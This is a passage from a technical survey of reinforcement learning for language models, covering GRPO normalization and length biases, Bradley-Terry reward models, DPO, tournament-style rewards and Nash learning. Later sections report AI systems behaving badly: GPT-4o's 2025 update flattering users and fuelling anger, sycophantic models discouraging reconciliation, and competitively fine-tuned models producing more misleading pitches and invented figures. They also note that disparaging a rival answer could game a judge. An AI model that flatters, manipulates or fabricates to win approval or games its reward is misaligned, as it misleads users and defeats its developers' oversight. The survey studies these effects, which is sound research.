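Davis and Recht's formula gives the size of the bias. The table shows κ(p), the weight that GRPO places on a small improvement in a prompt's success rate:

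| Group size | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| Very large | 4.59 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

In very large groups, the bias can make training lower the average success rate. Suppose a change to the weights raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 10% but lowers it on a medium one from 50% to 44%. The sum of the two rates falls by one percentage point. The sum of 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.07, so GRPO would favor the change.

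*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the bias as larger advantages for very easy and very hard prompts. On these prompts, the one answer that scores differently from the rest does get a larger advantage, but the average size of the advantages across the group is smaller. With one correct answer in four, the average is 0.87, compared with 1 when two are correct. Evenly split groups therefore still have the larger average, though the difference is proportionally smaller than it would be without dividing by the standard deviation.

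Bay and Yearick measured the effect in a simulation of 6,000 prompts with realistic difficulties and groups of eight. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update with the division and 14.3% without it. The extra weight on hard prompts helped the hardest quarter reach an average success rate of 0.99 after 150 steps, compared with 0.88 without the division. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not hurt performance on another. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, and the simulation can't measure the trade-offs this creates.

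Researchers still dispute whether the division helps in practice. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as an adaptive step size, which lengthens the steps on prompts where the reward varies little. But according to an analysis in *RAGEN-2* (2026), the division also amplifies the noise on those prompts.

Experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggest that the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the type of reward. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact checking, but it improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when a reward model provided the scores. A reward model's scores contain errors, so two equally good answers might receive 0.51 and 0.49. In a group of two, the division turns that meaningless difference into advantages of 1 and −1, the same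 as for scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Longer wrong answers

The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, and Liu and colleagues showed that dividing by the answer's length creates a second bias. In the group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token therefore carries a weight of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. As a result, the update discourages the tokens of long wrong answers less than those of short ones. It also encourages the tokens of short correct answers more than those of long ones.

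Liu and colleagues argue that the GRPO formula itself may have caused some of the growth in answer length when DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model. Many researchers had taken the longer answers as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues' version, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. It stopped wrong answers from continually growing longer during training while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks.

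The length bias does not come from comparing answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, which uses a critic instead of a group, and some of that code was older than GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same length and dividing by that length is harmless.

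### When rewards differ in size

When rewards are either 0 or 1, every success gets the same reward. If one kind of answer is more likely to succeed than another, it has a higher average advantage, because every gap b_s − a_s is positive. This isn't guaranteed when rewards can take other values.

Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the better answer has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however large or small the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 10 and 9.99 give the same advantages as rewards of 10 and 0. GRPO with two samples therefore favors answers that usually score higher than another sample, even if their average reward is lower.

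Larger groups can have the same problem. Suppose a model is learning to speed up programs and the reward measures the improvement. Nearly all its samples make a routine edit that always earns 0.5. Occasionally it tries an ambitious rewrite, which earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The rewrite's average reward is 1, twice that of the routine edit.

When a rewrite appears in a group of G, the other G − 1 samples will usually all be routine edits. Let d be the difference between its reward and 0.5. The rewrite's reward differs from the group's mean by d(G − 1)/G, and the standard deviation is |d|√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other cancels the size of d and leaves

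+√(G − 1) if the rewrite succeeds and −√(G − 1) if it fails.

In a group of four, the numbers are:

| Result of the rewrite | Probability | Rewrite's advantage | Rewrite's advantage without the division | Each routine edit's advantage | Each routine edit's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, reward 10 | 0.1 | +1.73 | +7.125 | −0.58 | 0.5 |
| Failure, reward 0 | 0.9 | −1.73 | −0.375 | +0.58 | 0.5 |
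| **Average** | | **−1.39** | **+0.375** | **+0.46** | **0.5** |

On average, GRPO makes the rewrite less probable, even though it earns twice as much reward. This would still happen if a success were worth 1,000 instead of 10. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the rewrite's average advantage is positive, and training makes it more probable.

A larger group doesn't help when it contains only one rewrite. The rewrite's average advantage is then −0.8√(G − 1), which is −2.1 for eight samples and −6.3 for 64. Larger groups help only once they regularly contain many rewrites. In the limit that Vojnovic and Yun analyze, the group is very large and each kind of answer keeps a fixed share of it. The standard deviation then no longer depends on any single sample, and the kind of answer with the higher mean reward again has the higher average advantage. But a rare kind of answer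 may never become common enough for this to happen. As training makes it rarer, it is more often alone in its group, and the policy can settle on the routine edit, with an average reward of 0.5.

This outcome is bad for the developer, but it isn't spite, because the routine edits earn 0.5 whether the rewrite succeeds or fails. Only their advantages change. Training favors the routine edits because the rewrite's rare success earns a reward so large that it inflates the standard deviation used to scale its own advantage. The result resembles risk aversion, since training gives up a higher average for a better result most of the time.

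Combining several rewards has caused related problems. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received an extra reward at each step for predicting what they would observe next. If such a reward is the only part of the total that varies within a group, reducing its coefficient does not weaken it as it normally would, because the numerator and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor and the advantage stays the same. Training collapsed at every coefficient tested across a tenfold range.

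A total can also hide which rewards an answer earned. Suppose a program awards one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. In a group of two where the other answer earns neither point, an answer gets an advantage of 1 whether it earns both points or only one. *SAW* (2026) describes GDPO, a variant of GRPO that reduces this problem by normalizing each reward separately before adding them.

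### Variants in use in 2026

Developers now choose among many versions of GRPO, most of which change one or two terms of the original formula. The table lists the best known:

| Variant | Main change | Divides by the group's standard deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Uses the mean of the other samples as the baseline | No |
| Dr. GRPO | Drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length | No |
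| DAPO | Replaces groups with equal rewards, averages over all the tokens in the group, and sets separate upper and lower limits for the clip | Yes |
| GSPO | Computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token | Yes |
| SAPO | Replaces the clip with a weight that declines smoothly | Yes |
| GDPO | Normalizes each reward separately before adding them | Yes, for each reward |

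RLOO is older than GRPO, but libraries and guides usually present the two together. GSPO gives each answer one ratio, the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for national AI programs, uses GSPO with the original advantage formula and notes that this ratio suits mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* also keeps the original advantages in its GRPO runs, but replaces the clip with a rule that ignores a token once its probability has moved more than 0.2 in the direction its advantage favors.

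The defaults in training software have moved away from the 2024 formula too. Hugging Face's library omits the KL penalty by default, because several studies found it unnecessary, and no longer divides by each answer's length. It still divides by the group's standard deviation by default. Users can turn this off or use the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which gives a single unusual reward less influence over its own scaling. By default, EasyDeL, another training library, averages over tokens the way DAPO does and also divides by the group's standard deviation.

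## Reward models trained on pairs of answers

A program can check how many divisors 360 has, but not whether a poem is moving or advice is wise. To score poems and advice, developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between two answers. These choices compare finished texts, and the reward model later scores each of the policy's new answers by itself. So although every choice has a winner and a loser, and looks more like a contest than anything in GRPO, the pairs don't reward the policy for harming a rival. The policy can still learn hostility from the reward model if the people who made the choices preferred hostile answers.

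### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning choices into scores is an old problem in statistics. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced the standard solution in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. Each item has a score r, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

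The function σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

A reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by reducing a loss. For each recorded choice, the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

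which is small when the model gave the actual choice a high probability:

| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 102 | 101 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. These changes get smaller as the prediction improves. If raters prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the total loss is lowest when A's score is log 3, or 1.10 points, higher than B's, because σ(1.10) = 0.75.

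The first and last rows of the table have the same loss because adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of −3 doesn't mean an answer is bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the usual KL penalty. The second result parallels the one for baselines that depend only on the prompt.

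### From choices to a reward for one answer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. People watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers compared the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, which also predict the result of a game from a difference in points. They assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes no matter how large the difference between two clips.

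In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model with six billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' own answers average zero.

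The next stage did not use pairs of answers. The policy received a customer's prompt and wrote one answer, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The roughly 31,000 prompts in this stage had no human labels. The answers that contractors had rejected earlier were not in the policy's input, and they had no rewards that a new answer could reduce. They affected this stage only through the reward model's weights.

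InstructGPT used PPO, but the same holds for GRPO, because this kind of reward model scores each answer separately. This *pointwise* scoring is the most common pattern in reward models, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

Developers can also keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and training new reward models on them. Christiano and colleagues updated the policy and the reward model in parallel. When an answer loses a comparison, later reward models may give similar answers lower scores. But each policy update treats the current reward function as fixed, so it doesn't reinforce an answer for lowering another answer's score under a future reward model.

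### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It uses a formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL penalty. Under that policy, the reward of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Z(x) would be extremely expensive to calculate, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss becomes

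−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

Each update raises the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The loss uses both answers throughout training, but they are fixed text from a dataset. In the standard version, the policy generates no text during training, so it cannot affect the rejected answer.

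DPO does have a side effect that resembles spite. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for the probabilities of both answers to fall toward zero, which many earlier papers also reported. The formula allows this because it depends on a difference. If β = 0.1 and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.52 if the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected one becomes a hundred times less probable. The preferred answer becomes less probable but gains relative to the rejected one, much like the player who gives up 10 points to remove 30 from a partner.

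The resemblance to competition ends there, because the optimizer lowers both probabilities by changing the weights. The text of the preferred answer doesn't make the rejected answer less likely, so the update doesn't teach the policy to write text that damages a rival. The practical problem is that the lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

### When one score per answer is not enough

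The Bradley-Terry model assumes that if people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only nine free numbers to fit them all. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for when the model fits. For every pair in the data, the odds that raters choose A over B must equal h(A)/h(B), where h assigns a positive number to each answer to the prompt. This holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its probability under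 the source of chosen answers divided by its probability under the source of rejected ones. An answer that the good generator produces twice as often as the bad one scores log 2, or about 0.69.

If the condition fails, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the real choices on average, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If it contains no comparisons of C with A, A scores 1.39 points above B, and B scores 1.39 above C. The model then predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, although C beats A 80% of the time. An answer's score can therefore depend on which other answers it is compared with in the dataset.

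Differences between raters can also distort a reward model's ranking of answers. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof about preferences that depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as who the rater is. If the dataset draws its pairs uniformly, training ranks answers by their average chance of winning, known as the *Borda count*, instead of by their average value to the raters. In the paper's own experiments, which trained language models to predict outcomes and drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, even the Borda ranking failed to hold in 107 of 153 conditions. Collecting more pairs wouldn't necessarily reveal the different groups of raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying these groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

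Using AI judges to label the pairs doesn't remove these problems. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, preferences formed cycles in 4.7% of cases tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random mistakes could produce some cycles even if a judge had one consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four domains, including jokes and moral dilemmas, and varied the wording and order of the questions. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were larger than any single ranking with random noise could explain.

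A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted a mixture of about five rankings, whereas Gemma 4 31B's fitted one. A reward model trained on DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices would average over conflicting rankings.

These failures can make a reward model score the wrong answer higher, but one answer still can't reduce another's reward, because even a badly fitted score depends only on the prompt and the answer being scored.

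### Reward models that write a judgment

Many newer reward models are *generative*: a language model reads two answers and writes which is better, often after some reasoning, instead of producing a number directly. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *GRAM* that a conventional reward model did better on data like its training set, while a generative one did better on unfamiliar data. Their own generative model first learned to write pairs of answers without preference labels and then learned to choose between them. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 11.0 points higher than that of a conventional model with the same eight-billion-parameter starting point. They also showed that their loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that discourages overconfidence, so the training is more like a conventional reward model's than it might seem.

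Another generative system, *Open Rubric System* (2026), judges pairs of answers against written criteria. It averaged 89.4 on four tests of reward models, compared with 84.3 for the strongest open model that produces a score directly.

Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each answer. GRAM obtains one by comparing the new answer with a reference answer and using the probability that the judge prefers the new one. It averages this probability over both orders, since judges can favor whichever answer comes first. The reward again depends on a second text, but the reference answer receives no reward in that comparison, so there is no reward for the policy to reduce.

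This conversion also loses some of the judge's advantage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a conventional and a generative reward model on the same data. The generative one was much better at ranking pairs, but policies trained with its probabilities gained little. *RRC* explains that these probabilities are poorly calibrated as scores, especially when the judge reasons before choosing. It proposes using rankings instead, including rankings of the policy's own samples against one another. Ranking the samples this way makes each one's reward depend on the others.

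### When raters prefer hostile answers

Reward models have a more direct route to spite. Macé and colleagues describe several routes to a spiteful motive, including learning it from human preferences or demonstrations that are consistent with spite. People often value revenge for its own sake, and Macé and colleagues cite a review of evidence that people don't consciously weigh deterrence when deciding how to take revenge. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much the other side's gain must be their own loss, and a reward model could learn to favor that assumption too.

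Suppose a user writes that a coworker took credit for their project. One answer suggests talking to the coworker, and the other explains how to sabotage the coworker's next presentation. If raters choose the sabotage 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when that answer scores log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, points higher. A policy trained on these scores will write vengeful advice more often. The coworker has no reward and isn't in any comparison group. The policy gets a higher reward because raters liked the advice, and the rejected answer's lower score doesn't add to that reward.

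Absolute ratings could teach a reward model the same preference. If raters gave the vengeful answer 6 out of 7 and the calm one 4, a model trained to predict those ratings would also favor revenge. If raters preferred the calm answer, a model trained on either format would favor it. Some theory supports this overlap. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing the error in individual ratings also lowers an upper limit on how badly a model can misorder pairs. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model mainly needs to get the order right, and that ordinary yes-or-no classifiers can also do this.

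A real example is ChatGPT's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try to please users in unintended ways, including by fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this feedback encouraged the behavior without comparing answers. The episode is evidence that user approval can reward hostile content, but a model that fuels a user's anger doesn't necessarily value harm for its own sake.

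In the experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. Its answers also made them less willing to repair the conflict, and were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's perspective. A developer who used these quality ratings as rewards would favor answers that make reconciliation less likely, even if no rater wanted to hurt anyone.

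The format can still matter when raters feel differently about an answer, because a choice doesn't record how strongly someone feels. But neither format reliably favors the less hostile answer. If everyone rates a harmless joke 4 out of 7, while 60% of raters give an insulting joke 5 and the other 40% give it 1, the insulting joke wins 60% of comparisons but averages only 3.4. The average rating then favors the harmless joke, which the minority prefers. If 40% of raters instead give the insulting joke 7 and the rest give it 3, it loses most comparisons but has the higher average, 4.6.

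The raters chosen and the instructions they receive matter more directly. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT learned the preferences of its contractors and researchers, not human values in general. They screened contractors partly for how well they spotted harmful answers. But when a user asked for something potentially harmful, they told the contractors labeling training data to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters could therefore reverse their ranking of the same two answers under different instructions, with no change to the Bradley-Terry loss.

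Macé and colleagues suggest filtering out human feedback that could select for spite. Such feedback is hard to recognize because they also want agents to punish uncooperative behavior in some situations. A rater may prefer an answer that responds harshly to a cheat because they want to deter further cheating or because they enjoy seeing the cheat suffer, and a single choice between two answers isn't enough to tell which.

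## Rewards that rank sampled answers against one another

A reward model usually scores each answer by itself. Several methods published in 2026 instead calculate the reward by comparing the policy's own samples, so an answer gets a higher reward when it is judged better than the others in its group. With such a reward, a better answer in the group lowers another answer's reward as well as its advantage, so the earlier proof about independent samples no longer applies without changes. Its conclusion still holds as long as the judge responds only to quality, because an answer can then lower another's reward only by being better, which is what the developer wants to encourage.

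### Four answers and their win rates

Suppose the policy writes four poems for the same prompt, and a judge's choices between them follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Let each poem's reward be its *win rate*, meaning its average probability of beating the other three. Poem A beats the others with probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so its reward is 0.85. The table also shows what happens if poem B is better and scores 3:

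| Poem | Score | Win rate | Score if B is better | Win rate if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | 0.63 | 3 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.30 |
| D | −1 | 0.15 | −1 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | **2** | | **2** |

A's reward falls from 0.85 to 0.70, although its text hasn't changed. The rewards still add up to 2 because the two win probabilities in each of the six pairs add up to 1, and the program divides each poem's sum by three. In a group of G answers, the rewards always add up to G/2 and average 1/2, whereas with a checker only the advantages have a constant sum.

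In the biologists' classification, B's improvement would count as selfish, because B gains and the others lose. But losing rank doesn't harm a poem in any ordinary sense. Poem A is as good as it was before, and no separate agent is worse off, because the same weights wrote all four poems.

### What the update improves

Let w(y, y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′, so that w(y, y′) + w(y′, y) = 1. The reward of sample i is the average of w(y_i, y_j) over the other samples in its group. The policy generates those samples separately, so the average reward for writing y is

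W(y) = E[w(y, y′)], where y′ is another answer from the current policy.

This is the chance that y beats a typical answer from the policy. The group's mean is the constant 1/2, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged:

E[(W(y) − ½) ∇ log π(y)] = E[W(y) ∇ log π(y)].

The right-hand side is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, a frozen copy of the policy that generated the group. Each update therefore makes an answer more probable if it would beat the opponent's answers more than half the time. The next group comes from the updated policy, so the opponent improves too.

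A leave-one-out baseline needs a closer look. It brings the other samples' rewards into the update for sample i, and the earlier proof needed those rewards not to depend on y_i. With win rates they do depend on it. But the total is fixed, so the mean of the other rewards is (G/2 − r_i)/(G − 1), and the advantage is

r_i − (G/2 − r_i)/(G − 1) = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − ½).

This is the same advantage as before, multiplied by 4/3 in a group of four. An answer's reward rises here exactly when the other answers' average reward falls, so the baseline adds no separate incentive to lower that average. Training also discourages spite, since a poem that lowered both its own win rate and B's would raise C's or D's and become less probable.

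All of this assumes that an answer influences the judge only through its own quality. If a judge reads two answers together, text in one that disparages the other could sway the judgment, and such text would then earn a higher reward.

### Tournaments between samples

Developers turned to ranking because scoring each answer separately often fails to distinguish between good answers. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports, with a language model as the judge. As the policy improved, the scores within a group bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same answer repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then amplified this noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge's choices between two answers are more stable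 than its separate scores.

Comparing every pair is expensive, since eight answers form 28 pairs. ArenaRL uses a seeded knockout tournament instead:

1. The policy writes one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and samples the other seven at random.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first answer, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. The top-ranked answer meets the bottom-ranked one, the second meets the seventh, and so on. Winners advance.
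4. The program ranks the answers by how far they got and breaks ties using their average scores.
5. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the last answer 0, with the others evenly spaced between them. GRPO then computes the advantages as usual.

This takes 14 comparisons, each made in both orders, as with GRAM. In a trial on travel planning, policies trained with the knockout beat reference answers 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for policies trained on all pairs. Every group of eight has the same set of rewards, and so the same standard deviation, which means that dividing by it doesn't shift weight between prompts as it does in ordinary GRPO.

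In the main experiments, ArenaRL won 41.8% of travel comparisons, and GRPO with separately scored answers won 16.4%. On research reports, the figures were 64.3% and 25.2%, counting only valid answers. But ArenaRL's judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas GRPO's judge received only the final answer, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of ranking.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several simpler tournaments for each group. The program shuffles eight answers into pairs or fours, and the judge picks the winners using criteria written for that prompt. Each winner gets a point and advances. The program reshuffles all eight answers before each new tournament, then adds up the points from every tournament and rescales the totals so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst 0. It also adds a point for following the required format. With pairs, one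 tournament takes seven judge calls, so three take 21, compared with 28 for judging every possible pair and eight for scoring each answer separately.

Ranking makes progress harder to see during training. If rewards are win rates, their average is 1/2 however good the answers are. Yang and colleagues note that tournament rewards are not a reliable sign of convergence, so they measured performance on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. After one pass through the training data, three tournaments per group gave a score of 52.28, comparing all pairs gave 46.25, and the best method that scored each answer separately gave 42.79.

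The number of tournaments had an erratic effect. Using four instead of three reduced the score to 46.33. After a second pass, the best of ten tournament settings reached 55.09, compared with 50.71 for the best method that scored each answer separately, but two tournament settings scored below 48. Each result came from a single training run, so some of the variation is probably noise.

*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the computation needed for ranking by storing a few earlier answers to each prompt in order of quality, starting with four. The judge reads each new answer separately and places it between two stored ones. It then directly ranks new answers against one another only if they fall in the same gap. The eight new answers receive evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. The stored answers serve as reference points and receive no reward.

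*RankBuffer* also provides a useful comparison of the methods, with the same policy, judge and number of training steps for each:

| Method | Source of the reward | Average score on four tests | Judge calls | Tokens read and written by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Separate scores | 53.06 | 31,374 | 25 million |
| All pairs | Ranking by win rate | 56.38 | 103,035 | 188 million |
| Tournament-GRPO | Three knockouts | 56.82 | 84,000 | 157 million |
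| RankBuffer | Placement among stored answers | 57.27 | 36,861 | 89 million |
| ArenaRL | Seeded knockout | 57.47 | 101,388 | 155 million |

All four ranking methods scored at least three points higher than GRPO. However, the same language model judged the answers in training and on the tests, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's preferences more closely. The same may be true of Tournament-GRPO, which also used one judge for training and testing.

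### Ranks made from separate scores

A program can also rank answers without showing a judge two of them together. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has an ordinary reward model score each answer by itself, then keeps only the order. The best answer gets an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, with the rest evenly spaced. For the four poems, the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Raising B's score from 1 to 1.9 changes none of them, but raising it to 3 makes A and B swap advantages. Text that disparages another answer can't affect a comparison, because the reward model reads only one answer at a time.

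Choi and colleagues chose ranks because reward models learn from choices between answers, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps. They used GPT-5 to compare GOPO's policies with GRPO's at the same training step. On summarization and chat, GOPO won between 50% and 60% of comparisons at most steps. It also reached GRPO's highest validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates, since GOPO's average squared advantage is 1.7 times GRPO's in groups of eight.

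Where a checker marks answers correct or incorrect, a ranking can also distinguish between answers with the same mark. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, found that late in GRPO training, fewer than 40% of prompts produced both correct and incorrect answers. The other prompts, whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, gave no training signal. Their method, RLRR, adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for an answer's rank, which is too small for a wrong answer to earn more than a correct one. The ranking puts correct answers first and then favors shorter ones. A model that reads four answers at a time decides the remaining order.

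This creates a problem when all eight answers are correct. The lowest-ranked one gets a below-average reward, so training would discourage it even though it is correct and only slightly worse than the others. RLRR therefore limits the negative advantage of a correct answer to −0.001. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RLRR averaged 55.4 on mathematics, compared with 53.4 for GRPO, and 24.8 on logic puzzles, compared with 12.5. A version that used only ranks, with no separate reward for correctness, scored 55.5 on mathematics but 18.8 on logic.

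### Nash learning from human feedback

Comparisons can also guide training when preferences form a cycle and no consistent ranking exists. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a *preference model* that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. If this model can use only the difference between the answers' separate scores, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. Without that restriction, it can represent cycles.

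The aim is to find a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′).

Munos and colleagues describe this as a game in which two players each choose a policy. One player's payoff is P(π beats π′) and the other's is 1 − P(π beats π′), so the payoffs add to 1. If both choose π*, neither can do better by changing policy alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls π* the von Neumann winner.

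If one answer beats or ties with every other, a policy that always gives it is an equilibrium. When preferences form a cycle, there may be no such answer. Suppose there are three answers, X, Y and Z, and three equally common types of people. One type prefers Y to X, another prefers X to Z, and the last prefers Z to Y. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. Y then beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats Y, each two-thirds of the time. Any policy that always gives the same answer can therefore be beaten by one that always gives another. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

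Munos and colleagues then make the types slightly unequal, at 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. A Bradley-Terry reward model now scores X a little higher than the others, and a policy that maximizes this reward always gives X. If the first type is instead slightly more common than the other two, the policy switches entirely to Y. The equilibrium changes much less. With the 30/35/35 split, it gives X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30%. They argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

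The opponent in training is another version of the same model. In one algorithm it is a blend of the current policy and the initial one, and in another it approximates an average of past policies. For each prompt, the policy and the opponent write one answer each. The policy's reward is the probability that people prefer its answer. Training only against the latest copy could send the policy around the cycle, from X to Y to Z and back. Munos and colleagues prove that with the blended opponent, the policy instead converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty, provided each answer has its own adjustable probability.

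This is a constant-sum game, unlike the sets of advantages that merely add up to zero. But a player's only move is to write an answer. The policy can't damage the opponent's text, so it wins more often only by writing answers that the preference model favors.

### Competing for an audience

An answer that wins a comparison may still be bad for people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had a language model write two sales pitches for the same product, two speeches for the same political candidate or two posts about the same news article. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose one of the two. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to the source material.

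Training made the messages more successful in nearly all cases. In a check with real people, a trained model's product descriptions won 56.2% of 925 choices against those of the original model. But harmful content also tended to increase. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
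|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Invented figures in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

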